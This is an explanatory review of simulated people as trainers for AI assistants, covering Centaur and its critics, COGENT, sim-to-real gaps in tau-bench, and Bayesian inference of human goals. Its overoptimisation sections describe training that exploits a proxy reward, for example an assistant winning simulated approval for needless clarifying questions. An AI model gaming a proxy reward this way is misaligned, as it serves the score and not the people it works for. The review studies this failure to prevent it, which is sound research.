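Other researchers soon objected to the word "cognition" in the title. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. Their main complaint is that it proposes no mechanism of the kind ACT-R does. One of them, Christian Lebiere, co-wrote a standard book on ACT-R.

A model built on a specific cognitive mechanism cannot produce every pattern of behavior. ACT-R, for example, could not model a person whose memories became easier to recall as time passed, or who remembered long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn either pattern if its training data contained it.

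A developer who only wants the right responses may not care about this as long as the situations resemble those in Psych-101. But a system in training will try things that no participant faced, and in those cases ACT-R's assumptions would still limit what the simulated person can do, while Centaur has no such limits built in. A wrong mechanism can also transfer badly, though, as the specialised model did when the researchers added a third option.

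Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. This objection is less convincing, because training adjusted only the added parameters, roughly ten per choice, and memorising the training participants' choices would not have helped Centaur predict those of new participants.

Their objection about the text is harder to answer. Centaur reads a written description of each experiment, while the original participants often saw pictures and had to react at speed. Nobody has tested whether people respond the same way to the written descriptions, which are arguably the versions that matter when the model simulates a chatbot's user.

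They add that Centaur does not specify how long any mental process takes. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it, accounting for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 per cent for the cognitive models. But a separate statistical model converted the uncertainty into response times, so the correlation is useful but does not explain what happens in people's minds during that time.

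In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring that a model shares people's mental processes because its output matches theirs. They call this the ascription fallacy. An aeroplane can fly, for example, without explaining how birds fly. They rate artificial systems on how closely their internal structure resembles the mind's, how many tasks they cover and how well their performance matches people's, so a system can't get a high rating from good predictions alone.

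They also tested other language models on the two-step task. These models had no special training on it but could look up a description of its structure. Some fit human choices almost as well as Centaur did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the special training also matched human brain scans closely. Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur's match with brain scans as a sign that it was becoming more like people.

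This experiment covers only one task, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. But the result weakens the case for Centaur as a theory of the mind, because models that nobody proposes as theories can produce similar numbers. It weakens the case for Centaur as a proxy for people much less. If anything, it suggests that a developer could sometimes use a cheaper model.

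### Telling simulated people from real ones

Two of Centaur's authors, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, later helped to test how human its behaviour is. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked beyond how well someone does on a task to how they go about it. (Three of the four authors work at a company called Proof of Human, whose name suggests a stake in machines being detectable.)

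The researchers first gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 50 runs for each agent. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured how often it would rank a random person as more human than a random agent. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rate was 0.55 on those 13 tasks when the classifier used only the scores, and 0.88 when it used features such as whether someone repeats a choice after a win.

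The second part of the study included Centaur, which reads only text, so the researchers kept three tasks that they could easily write out. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, they infer a hidden rule that changes without warning. In the Information Sampling Task, they pay to uncover tiles before making a judgement.

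They also trained other language models on these tasks in two ways. One was to imitate each human choice. The other added a penalty whenever the model's habits over a whole session differed from people's:

loss = choice loss + λ Σ wₖ [(fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

For each habit k, fₖ is the model's value, μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation among people, and the weights wₖ and λ set how much the habits count. If a model has just drawn from deck C and gives a 30 per cent chance of drawing from it again, its "stickiness" on that turn is 0.30. If people averaged 0.40 over a session with a standard deviation of 0.20 (invented numbers) and the model stayed at 0.30, the habit would add 0.25 to the sum before weighting.

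| System | Distance from people, in standard deviations | Sessions classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| The three agents | 1.07 to 1.65 | 20% or less |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Trained to imitate choices | 0.40 | 42% |
| Trained on habits as well | 0.22 | 66% |
| Trained to imitate choices, tested on another task | 0.62 | 17% |
| Trained on habits as well, tested on another task | 0.66 | 20% |

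Centaur is much closer to people than the ordinary agents. The 44 per cent figure may overstate this similarity, because the classifier had never seen Centaur during training, and one built to detect Centaur would probably do better. Training on habits gave the best imitation, but only on the task where the researchers had specified the habits. On a different task, agents trained either way fooled the classifier less often than Centaur did.

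These habits matter if the model is used to train another system. A simulated user that matched people's total earnings but gave up too quickly after a loss would teach an assistant to step in at the wrong time.

### Smaller and broader successors

Centaur might also ignore the task and extrapolate from a person's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) found that it kept much of its accuracy when they cut the text down to those choices or removed the instructions, but each study covered only four experiments.

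In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated the test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over random guessing. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing.

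So these models use the content of the task. But they were trained on complete texts, and the altered texts were unlike their training data, so the test doesn't show that earlier choices contain too little information. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do better.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the order of earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the model's predictions in an experiment where participants picked the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent, but it did change them in an experiment where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. A model that had learned the two designs should show this difference.

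Oh and Gobet also found that a model can predict people in familiar experiments with far fewer than 70 billion parameters. They trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and one with 600 million matched their reproduction of Centaur when they let training adjust enough of the model. Adding more participants of the same kind brought diminishing returns.

Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from outside the training set. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on these, though all fourteen beat it on familiar experiments. A small model may therefore be an adequate and very cheap proxy for people on a task it has seen, but a poor one on anything else.

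Other projects have moved beyond laboratory tasks. Be.FM draws on the behavioural science literature, Socrates on large social surveys that include respondents' demographic details, and HumanLLM on social media. Their aims range from matching the spread of answers in a population to predicting one individual. Oh and Gobet note that the Socrates team predicted individual answers more accurately when they trained the model on preference pairs linked to demographics than when they trained it by plain imitation.

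In GeCCo, an earlier project by Rmus and others, a language model writes a cognitive model as a short program with adjustable parameters, without being retrained. According to Oh and Gobet, these programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best handcrafted models. They are attractive for training because a developer can also read them and change one assumption at a time.

### COGENT: a simulated user made of modules

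Centaur chooses among the responses an experiment allows, but a software assistant's user looks around a screen, clicks, gets frustrated and gives up. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a user with modules inspired partly by ACT-R. It uses an existing language model, GPT-5.4, for most of the modules' work rather than training one on human choices.

One module captures the screen. Others determine what the simulated user notices and remembers, update the user's mood and intentions, and propose actions. The last module carries out the click or keystroke. Researchers can edit the user's memory, traits and moods because they are stored separately. In one demonstration, a simulated user with little initial frustration tried again when a report wouldn't open, while a very frustrated one tried once and decided to ask for help.

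Chi and colleagues compared COGENT's predictions with 1,208 recorded human actions on a computer. COGENT predicted the exact action 59.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 53.7 per cent of the time with a simple instruction to act like a user, and 52.2 per cent without it.

They then let the simulated users carry out 43 tasks on their own and scored how far each sequence of actions was from real people's, with lower scores being closer. COGENT scored 0.511 and the simple version 0.612. But COGENT calls the language model several times per action. When the simple version also got several calls and took a majority vote, it scored 0.532, which was not significantly different from COGENT. After adjusting for how much people differ from each other, none of the versions was significantly better than the rest. COGENT was still about twice as far from people as people were from one another.

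The psychological parts of COGENT contributed less than its design suggests. Its predictions did not detectably change when it was given the whole screen instead of only what a user would notice, or when its memory was limited to the current step. Its simulated moods were only partly realistic. States such as effort and frustration were related to one another much as they were in people's self-reports, with a rank correlation of 0.86. However, people who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while the simulated user tended to switch more, though not significantly.

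### What researchers have used these models for

BEAST has already helped train other systems, but those systems only predict what people do. Centaur has helped improve a theory. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the results of an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties.

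This rule beat the three strategies in the original study but still fitted much worse than Centaur. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two strategies allowed for this and fitted the data as well as Centaur did. Although this formula covers only one experiment, it could be more useful than Centaur for training another system, because it takes almost no computation to run and a developer can see what it assumes.

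The other uses are mostly proposals. Binz and colleagues suggest testing experimental designs on Centaur before recruiting people. Oh and Gobet would use their small models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists know how far a theory falls short. Chi and colleagues propose COGENT for interface design, accessibility research and the evaluation of software agents. None of the three studies trains an agent on its model's responses.

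A developer could easily connect Centaur to a learning loop like the one for the Ultimatum Game. A program would describe each offer in words, read off the probability that Centaur gives to acceptance, and accept the offer with that probability. But Centaur was trained on sessions of at most about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a transcript of 10,000 rounds would be several times longer, so the developer would have to keep starting new simulated people. That would work for one-off offers, but not for simulating a user who gets used to an assistant over months.

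## Does what is learned from a simulated person carry over to real people?

A model can predict people's everyday choices well, as Centaur does in familiar experiments, and still be a poor substitute for people in training. Its accuracy is an average over situations people have already been in, but a learning algorithm moves beyond those situations towards whatever scores highest. An action can score highly because people would like it or because the model overestimates how much they would. For example, if a simulated user never gets bored, an assistant can still earn approval for its twentieth clarifying question, even if a real person would have lost patience.

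### Why training finds the proxy's mistakes

Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers that people would value equally, and a proxy scores them with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score will typically be about 2.5 points above average, even though that answer is no better than the others. With 10,000 answers, the highest score will typically be about 3.9 points above average.

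Usually the answers do differ in value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real when the true values also follow a bell curve:

expected true value = proxy score × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors, with scores and values both measured from their averages. If V and E are both 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers has a score of about 3.5 but a true value of about 1.8. Such a proxy would pick the better of two random answers 75 per cent of the time, yet it overstates the value of its top-scoring answer by about a factor of two.

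With errors like these, picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set always helps, though quality improves less than the score does. Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is confident nonsense that the proxy scores at 10. The best-scoring of ten answers will be nonsense about 1 per cent of the time, and the best-scoring of 1,000 about 63 per cent of the time. Testing the proxy on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the problem.

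### Overoptimisation, measured with a stand-in for people

Overoptimisation means raising a proxy's score after the thing it stands for has stopped improving. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure where this begins, but asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

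They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy. One method was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They tracked how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point using the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

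best-of-n: gold score = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast real quality rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it rises and falls more gradually. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they raised n to 60,000.

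Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the original policy worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the trade-off between drift and gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How far to push a proxy also depends on how much human data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among random draws with the help of noisy comparisons. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, they find that

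achievable improvement ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The allowed drift should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41 per cent.

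Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct the reward model as the policy drifts, without collecting new labels. The reward model is most accurate on answers like the original policy's, because those are the answers people compared. The researchers refit it, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's. If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to produce one answer in a pair and twice as likely to produce the other, that comparison counts six times as much.

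On a summarisation task, a small model trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent with ordinary training. The gain on a chatbot task was only three or four points. Reweighting may account for little of this. The raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues flattened them, turning a weight of a million into roughly 1.01. They also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from a more recent policy. In a single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. Reweighting also cannot supply judgements about kinds of answer that nobody compared.

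In their main experiments, all three groups treated a network's score as the truth. Their results are strong evidence that overoptimisation happens when one network imitates another, and that more data delays it. But a developer can't use these results to predict when real users would start to object.

### Putting the trained systems in front of people

Trials with real people are rarer, and the oldest one covered here uses the cooking game Overcooked. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded roughly 16 games between people in each of five kitchen layouts and trained a network to imitate the players. They then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one artificial partner. Some partners had trained with the imitation network, and the others only with agents not modeled on people.

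The partners trained with the imitated human scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. Some of the other partners kept to one route to the serving counter even when the human was standing in the way. Real players learned to move, but the imitated human could not, so the simulation underestimated those partners.

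In a more worrying result from the same project, the researchers split their recordings in half and built an imitation of the same population from each half. A planning program played well when it had an exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with one imitation and played with the other. A system that relies on precise predictions of a person can therefore fail even when its model is based on the same population playing the same game.

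The imitated human may also have helped simply by being erratic, which forced its partner to cope with more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later tested four agents with 25 people. The best agent, CoMeDi, relies on a varied set of conventions for playing the game. It was the only one to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The result is narrow and the sample small, but it suggests that variety among simulated partners, as well as realism, could matter.

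*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) provides the most direct test for chatbots. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train assistants with different simulated users, including a language model playing the role of a user and a simulator that had learned to imitate users. People then talked to the assistants and said which they preferred.

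| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the learned simulator, against trained with the role-playing one | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

Training with the role-playing simulator produced no detectable benefit for people, even though the assistant earned higher rewards from that simulator. Training with the learned simulator produced only a modest benefit, since people still preferred the untrained assistant about two times in five. The same failure to generalise appeared when the researchers tested the assistants on simulators not used in their training, so they could have detected the problem without human participants.

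This makes results judged only by other models hard to interpret. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small assistant improved with every simulator it was trained on, according to checklists filled in by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those gains may be real, but the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator also looked better until people used it.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

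Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, looked for the differences that cause such failures. They used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same agent.

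The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. Their messages help to explain why:

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
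| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might say only that they want to return something. An agent trained on them would get little practice in asking for missing details or calming someone who is angry about a fee.

Simulators did no better as judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did, by 55 per cent of the length of the scale. The benchmark's own automatic check, which looks at the final state of a database, disagreed with people too. They considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check successful. (Customers can't see the database, so they may sometimes have been wrong.)

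Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5-mini's faults as a simulator by describing them in its instructions. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Four models that other researchers had built specially to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the leading general-purpose models. In the chatbot trial, by contrast, the learned simulator was the better trainer. The settings differ, since a τ-bench customer has to follow complicated instructions, which a small specialised model may fail to do. Still, the simulator with the best similarity score on one task may not train the best assistant for another.

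### Right on average, wrong about individuals

A simulator can match a population while misrepresenting most of the people in it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with τ-bench shopping tasks and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They picked 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it completed every time.

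By design, the agent's success rate with the simulated customer averaged 50 per cent, close to the 45.2 per cent it achieved with Americans. But at a given level of difficulty, the simulated and real rates differed by about 15 points on average. With real people, the agent completed the "impossible" tasks, which it had failed in all five simulated attempts, 30.8 per cent of the time. It completed tasks that had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts only 39.0 per cent of the time. Luck may explain part of the result for the impossible tasks, since an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five times running about a third of the time, but it doesn't readily explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent.

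The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A developer who relied on the simulated customer would have had a nearly correct average for the Standard American English speakers, but no sign that the agent did worse with the African American Vernacular English speakers.

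Some simulators, called "digital twins", aim to reproduce one particular person by predicting their later answers from their earlier ones or from facts about them. Matching a population is poor evidence that a simulator can do this. If half of all users want brief answers and half want long ones, a simulator that asks for brevity half the time matches the population perfectly but is right about any given user only half the time. The usual evidence is limited in this way. For example, Chi and colleagues compared a single run of COGENT's simulated moods with the median of 42 people, which does not show whether COGENT could reproduce any one of them.

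The fair test of a twin is to compare its predictions with the later answers of the person it models. Two reference points help interpret the result, namely the accuracy of always guessing the population's most common answer and the rate at which the person repeats their own earlier answers. A twin that matches 72 per cent of a person's answers is doing well if the person repeats 80 per cent of them when asked again, but it adds almost nothing if the most common answer would have matched 70 per cent.

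### A frontier model as the scarce expert

Expert judgement is harder to simulate than a shopper's. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study how to make better use of a small amount of expert feedback. They used a strong language model in place of a human expert and limited how much feedback it gave. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5. A weaker proxy model, based on the one being trained, did most of the scoring.

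Ye and Benton first measured how much the writers improved when the expert scored everything, which took around 100,000 judgements. Training on the uncorrected proxy produced 8 per cent of that improvement for stories and 39 per cent for plans before quality began to fall. They then alternated between training the writers on the proxy and updating the proxy with the expert's written comments on the writers' latest work. Fine-tuning the proxy on those comments produced about 80 per cent of the improvement for stories with as few as a twentieth of the judgements, and all of the improvement for plans with a tenth.

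When Ye and Benton left out the comments and trained the proxy only on the expert's numerical scores, overoptimisation set in within 200 training steps after every update. They also found that an overoptimised policy was difficult to repair, and that a proxy could make the writing worse even when its scores correlated positively with the expert's.

When the expert is a model, researchers can ask it for as many judgements as they like and see exactly when the proxy goes wrong. The experiment shows that the cycle of training and correction can work when the expert is available on demand and writes detailed comments. It doesn't show that people would write equally useful comments or judge as steadily after the first hundred stories. Opus's scores for the same story varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. Because Opus's judgement was the standard, a story that fooled it also counted as good.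 Ye and Benton acknowledge that their expert simplifies human preferences, and they ran each method only once or twice.

One of the less demanding versions still needed 3,000 judgements to start and 1,500 more at each update. At ten minutes per judgement, the first batch alone would take a human expert 500 hours.

### A procedure for checking a simulated person

These studies suggest a way to use a simulator without trusting it too far. The sample sizes and thresholds below are illustrative.

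1. **Set people and situations aside.** Before building the simulator, divide the human data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and test sets. Keep some whole kinds of situation out of training as well, such as refunds or angry customers. Recruit test users from every group that the system will serve, and report each group separately. Zhou and colleagues likewise advise using different conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it.

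2. **Build rival simulators.** Use at least three that make different assumptions, for example a cognitive model, a network trained on human records and a role-playing language model. Train with one or two and keep the others for testing. If the system improves only with the simulators it trained on, stop there, before spending money on people. If it improves with all of them, that is encouraging, but the simulators may share a fault, such as excessive politeness.

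3. **Collect real feedback throughout.** Ye and Benton checked 100 fresh outputs with their expert every 50 training steps when they were correcting the proxy through its instructions. A developer could similarly ask people to compare 100 outputs from the current version with 100 from the last approved one. The outputs have to come from the current version, because the proxy's new mistakes will be there. Carroll and colleagues recommend the same for game partners: record people playing with the latest agent, then retrain the human model.

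4. **Fix the stopping rule in advance.** Set a limit on drift from the original policy, and raise it only slowly as human data accumulate. Within that limit, continue if people prefer the new version in at least 55 of the 100 comparisons. Between 45 and 54, collect another 100 before deciding. Below 45, return to the last approved version and update the simulator with the new judgements, whatever the simulated score has done. If two updates in a row bring no improvement that people notice, the simulator has nothing more to teach.

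5. **Finish with new people.** The judgements that guided training can't also serve as the final test. Choosing the best of several versions from noisy human ratings favours the lucky ones, just as choosing the best of 100 answers does. Recruit people who have seen none of the versions and have them compare the finished system with the untrained one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a preference as small as the 58 per cent in the chatbot trial, a developer needs about 300 independent comparisons.

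Eight checks during training and one final test come to about 1,100 comparisons, roughly 1 per cent of the number Gao and colleagues generated for their proxies. Testing several groups separately would multiply the cost of the final test. If that is too expensive, the developer can still release the system to the groups that were tested.

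## How does a cognitive model turn human behaviour into a machine's goal?

Someone has to decide what a simulated user wants before that user can train an assistant. Researchers can also use a cognitive model in reverse, to try to infer what a real person wants from what they do and say.

### Weighing the possible goals

The calculation is the one behind the burger example, known as Bayes' rule:

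P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The machine starts with a prior probability for each candidate goal. It runs the cognitive model forward to compute the likelihood, which is the chance that someone with that goal would behave as observed. It then multiplies the two for each goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a woman is equally likely to prefer vegetables or doughnuts before she is observed entering a doughnut shop on her way to a vegetarian café. If the cognitive model gives a vegetable-lover a 5 per cent chance of entering and a doughnut-lover a 90 per cent chance, the probability that she prefers doughnuts is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or 95 per cent. If the model allows for temptation and raises the vegetable-lover's chance to 60 per cent, the probability that she prefers doughnuts falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

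The machine can then choose its own action by averaging over what she might want:

value of an action = Σ P(goal | behaviour) × value of the action under that goal

Suppose a machine is ordering a woman's lunch. Under one cognitive model, her behaviour implies a 95 per cent chance that she wants doughnuts. Under another, the same behaviour implies only a 60 per cent chance. The right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Asking her first guarantees the right meal, but the interruption reduces its value to 0.70. At 95 per cent, ordering doughnuts has an expected value of 0.90, so the machine orders them. At 60 per cent, the expected value is only 0.20, so it asks.

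More observations don't remove this dependence. If she enters the shop on three separate days and the visits are independent, the probability assigned to doughnuts is 99.98 per cent under the model without temptation and 77 per cent under the model with it.

### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers people's preferences while allowing for both ignorance and temptation. They give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A model could predict very well when she will smoke next and still be wrong about what she values.

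In one example, people walk around a small grid with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, passes a doughnut branch and goes in. This is odd whatever she prefers, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the branch Alice entered.

The researchers explain both walks with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and a larger k means a more impatient person. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

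A simplified version of Alice's walk, with one doughnut shop and invented values, shows the same reversal. A doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −6 a step later, for a total of 4. The café is worth 2 at once and 8 a step later, for a total of 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away, the café is five steps away, and k is 1.

| Where Alice is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 | 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.48 |
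| At the doughnut shop's door | 10/1 − 6/2 = 7.00 | 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67 |

Alice sets out for the café and changes her mind at the door. Economists call her a naive planner because she assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now. Beth, a sophisticated planner, discounts future rewards in the same way but predicts that she would change her mind at the door, so she avoids it.

The program isn't told which kind of planner it is observing. It tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, planner type, impatience and random noise, simulates each one, and weights it by how probable it makes the observed walk. From Alice's walk, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

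False beliefs can also explain behaviour. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. Her walk suggests a strong taste for noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence of her taste for noodles if she knew it was closed.

The program can also infer that someone prefers what she chooses less often. One person took three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café by the long route. The program assigned a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the long route only as a random error.

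Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's, assuming that people are good at explaining each other's behaviour in simple everyday scenes. In the first experiment, 120 participants rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk, and they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. But they had been told that the walker's beliefs were accurate and had seen two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café. In the second experiment, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The program's three leading explanations for each walk matched theirs.

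The third experiment, which used the three walks, provides much weaker evidence. The researchers report that a majority of participants, 54 per cent, thought the walker preferred the café, close to the program's 59 per cent. But that is 27 people out of 50, and coin tosses would produce at least that many about a third of the time. The result does show that people don't simply count choices. Two of the three walks ended with doughnuts, so if people only counted, nearly everyone would have said the walker preferred doughnuts.

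Agreement with observers also can't show that the program is right about the walker, because the walker in these experiments was a drawing. The researchers wanted a better standard than other people's guesses. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports a harder case from an interview with Evans, in which someone promises to clean the house but then can't resist a last-minute party. This could be a bias, or she could value living for the moment. Evans thinks that telling the two apart is difficult or even impossible in general. His program can do it for doughnuts partly because its designers decided beforehand that impatience doesn't count as part of what a person wants.

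### People who plan only a few steps ahead

People also fail to reach their goals because they can't think everything through. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, using a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. The player wants one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one example, a player uses her only key on the first door blocking the blue gem, without noticing that she needed to collect two other keys first. She can no longer get the gem, but anyone watching can tell that she wanted it.

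Many earlier methods can't draw this conclusion because they assume that the player's goal is always achievable. The researchers instead model a player who plans a little, acts, and then plans again:

1. The player draws a search budget, which limits how many positions she will consider. With the researchers' usual settings it averages 38.
2. She explores moves from where she is, favouring positions that seem to lead cheaply to her goal, with some randomness.
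3. When the budget runs out, she follows the partial plan to the most promising position she has found.
4. She plans again when she reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens.

The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), infers the goal by keeping a collection of hypothetical players, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the players whose plans match the move. It extends a plan only when the real player has made more moves than the plan covers, which also saves computation. In the maze, SIPS took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for a standard method that tries to work out the best action in every position beforehand.

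The difference from Boltzmann rationality shows most clearly when a player turns back. Boltzmann rationality treats people's errors as random slips in single actions, so undoing the last few moves counts as more noise. In one path, the player picked up a key, then went back for a second one that only the blue gem required. Eight human observers and SIPS switched to the blue gem as the likely goal, while a method based on Boltzmann rationality still rated the yellow one more likely. Over ten paths, six of them flawed or failed, the correlation with the observers' inferences was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann method.

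This was a pilot with very few people, and the accuracy results are closer. Halfway through a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of maze problems, compared with 60 per cent for a version of the Boltzmann method that the researchers had given the paths in advance. Three-quarters of the way through, SIPS was still at 74 per cent and the Boltzmann method had reached 80. The flawed paths in this test also came from the planning model that SIPS assumes. Real people may plan differently, but on paths from five of them SIPS was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a block-stacking game, so the model seems to be a reasonable approximation in these games.

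Someone may also act badly because she is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse an observer who infers the preferences of such a person as she improves. They assume either that her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero or that her choices gradually become Boltzmann-rational. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

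### Corrections, commands and demonstrations as choices

People reveal what they want in many ways. Lindner and El-Assady distinguish feedback about what a machine should do, such as a demonstration or a physical correction, from feedback about how well it is doing, such as a comparison or switching it off. A machine that receives several kinds of feedback needs a common way to combine them.

Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed one in 2020, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when the person doesn't think of it as a choice. Each option stands for some behaviour by the machine, and the person is more likely to choose an option if that behaviour earns more under her reward function r:

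P(choice c | r) ∝ exp(β × average reward under r of the behaviour that c stands for)

Here β sets how reliably she picks the better option. Kinds of feedback differ in the options she can choose from and in what each option stands for.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | That course of action |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given, including none | The robot's path after the push |
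| Command | Everything she could have said | The courses of action that fit the words |
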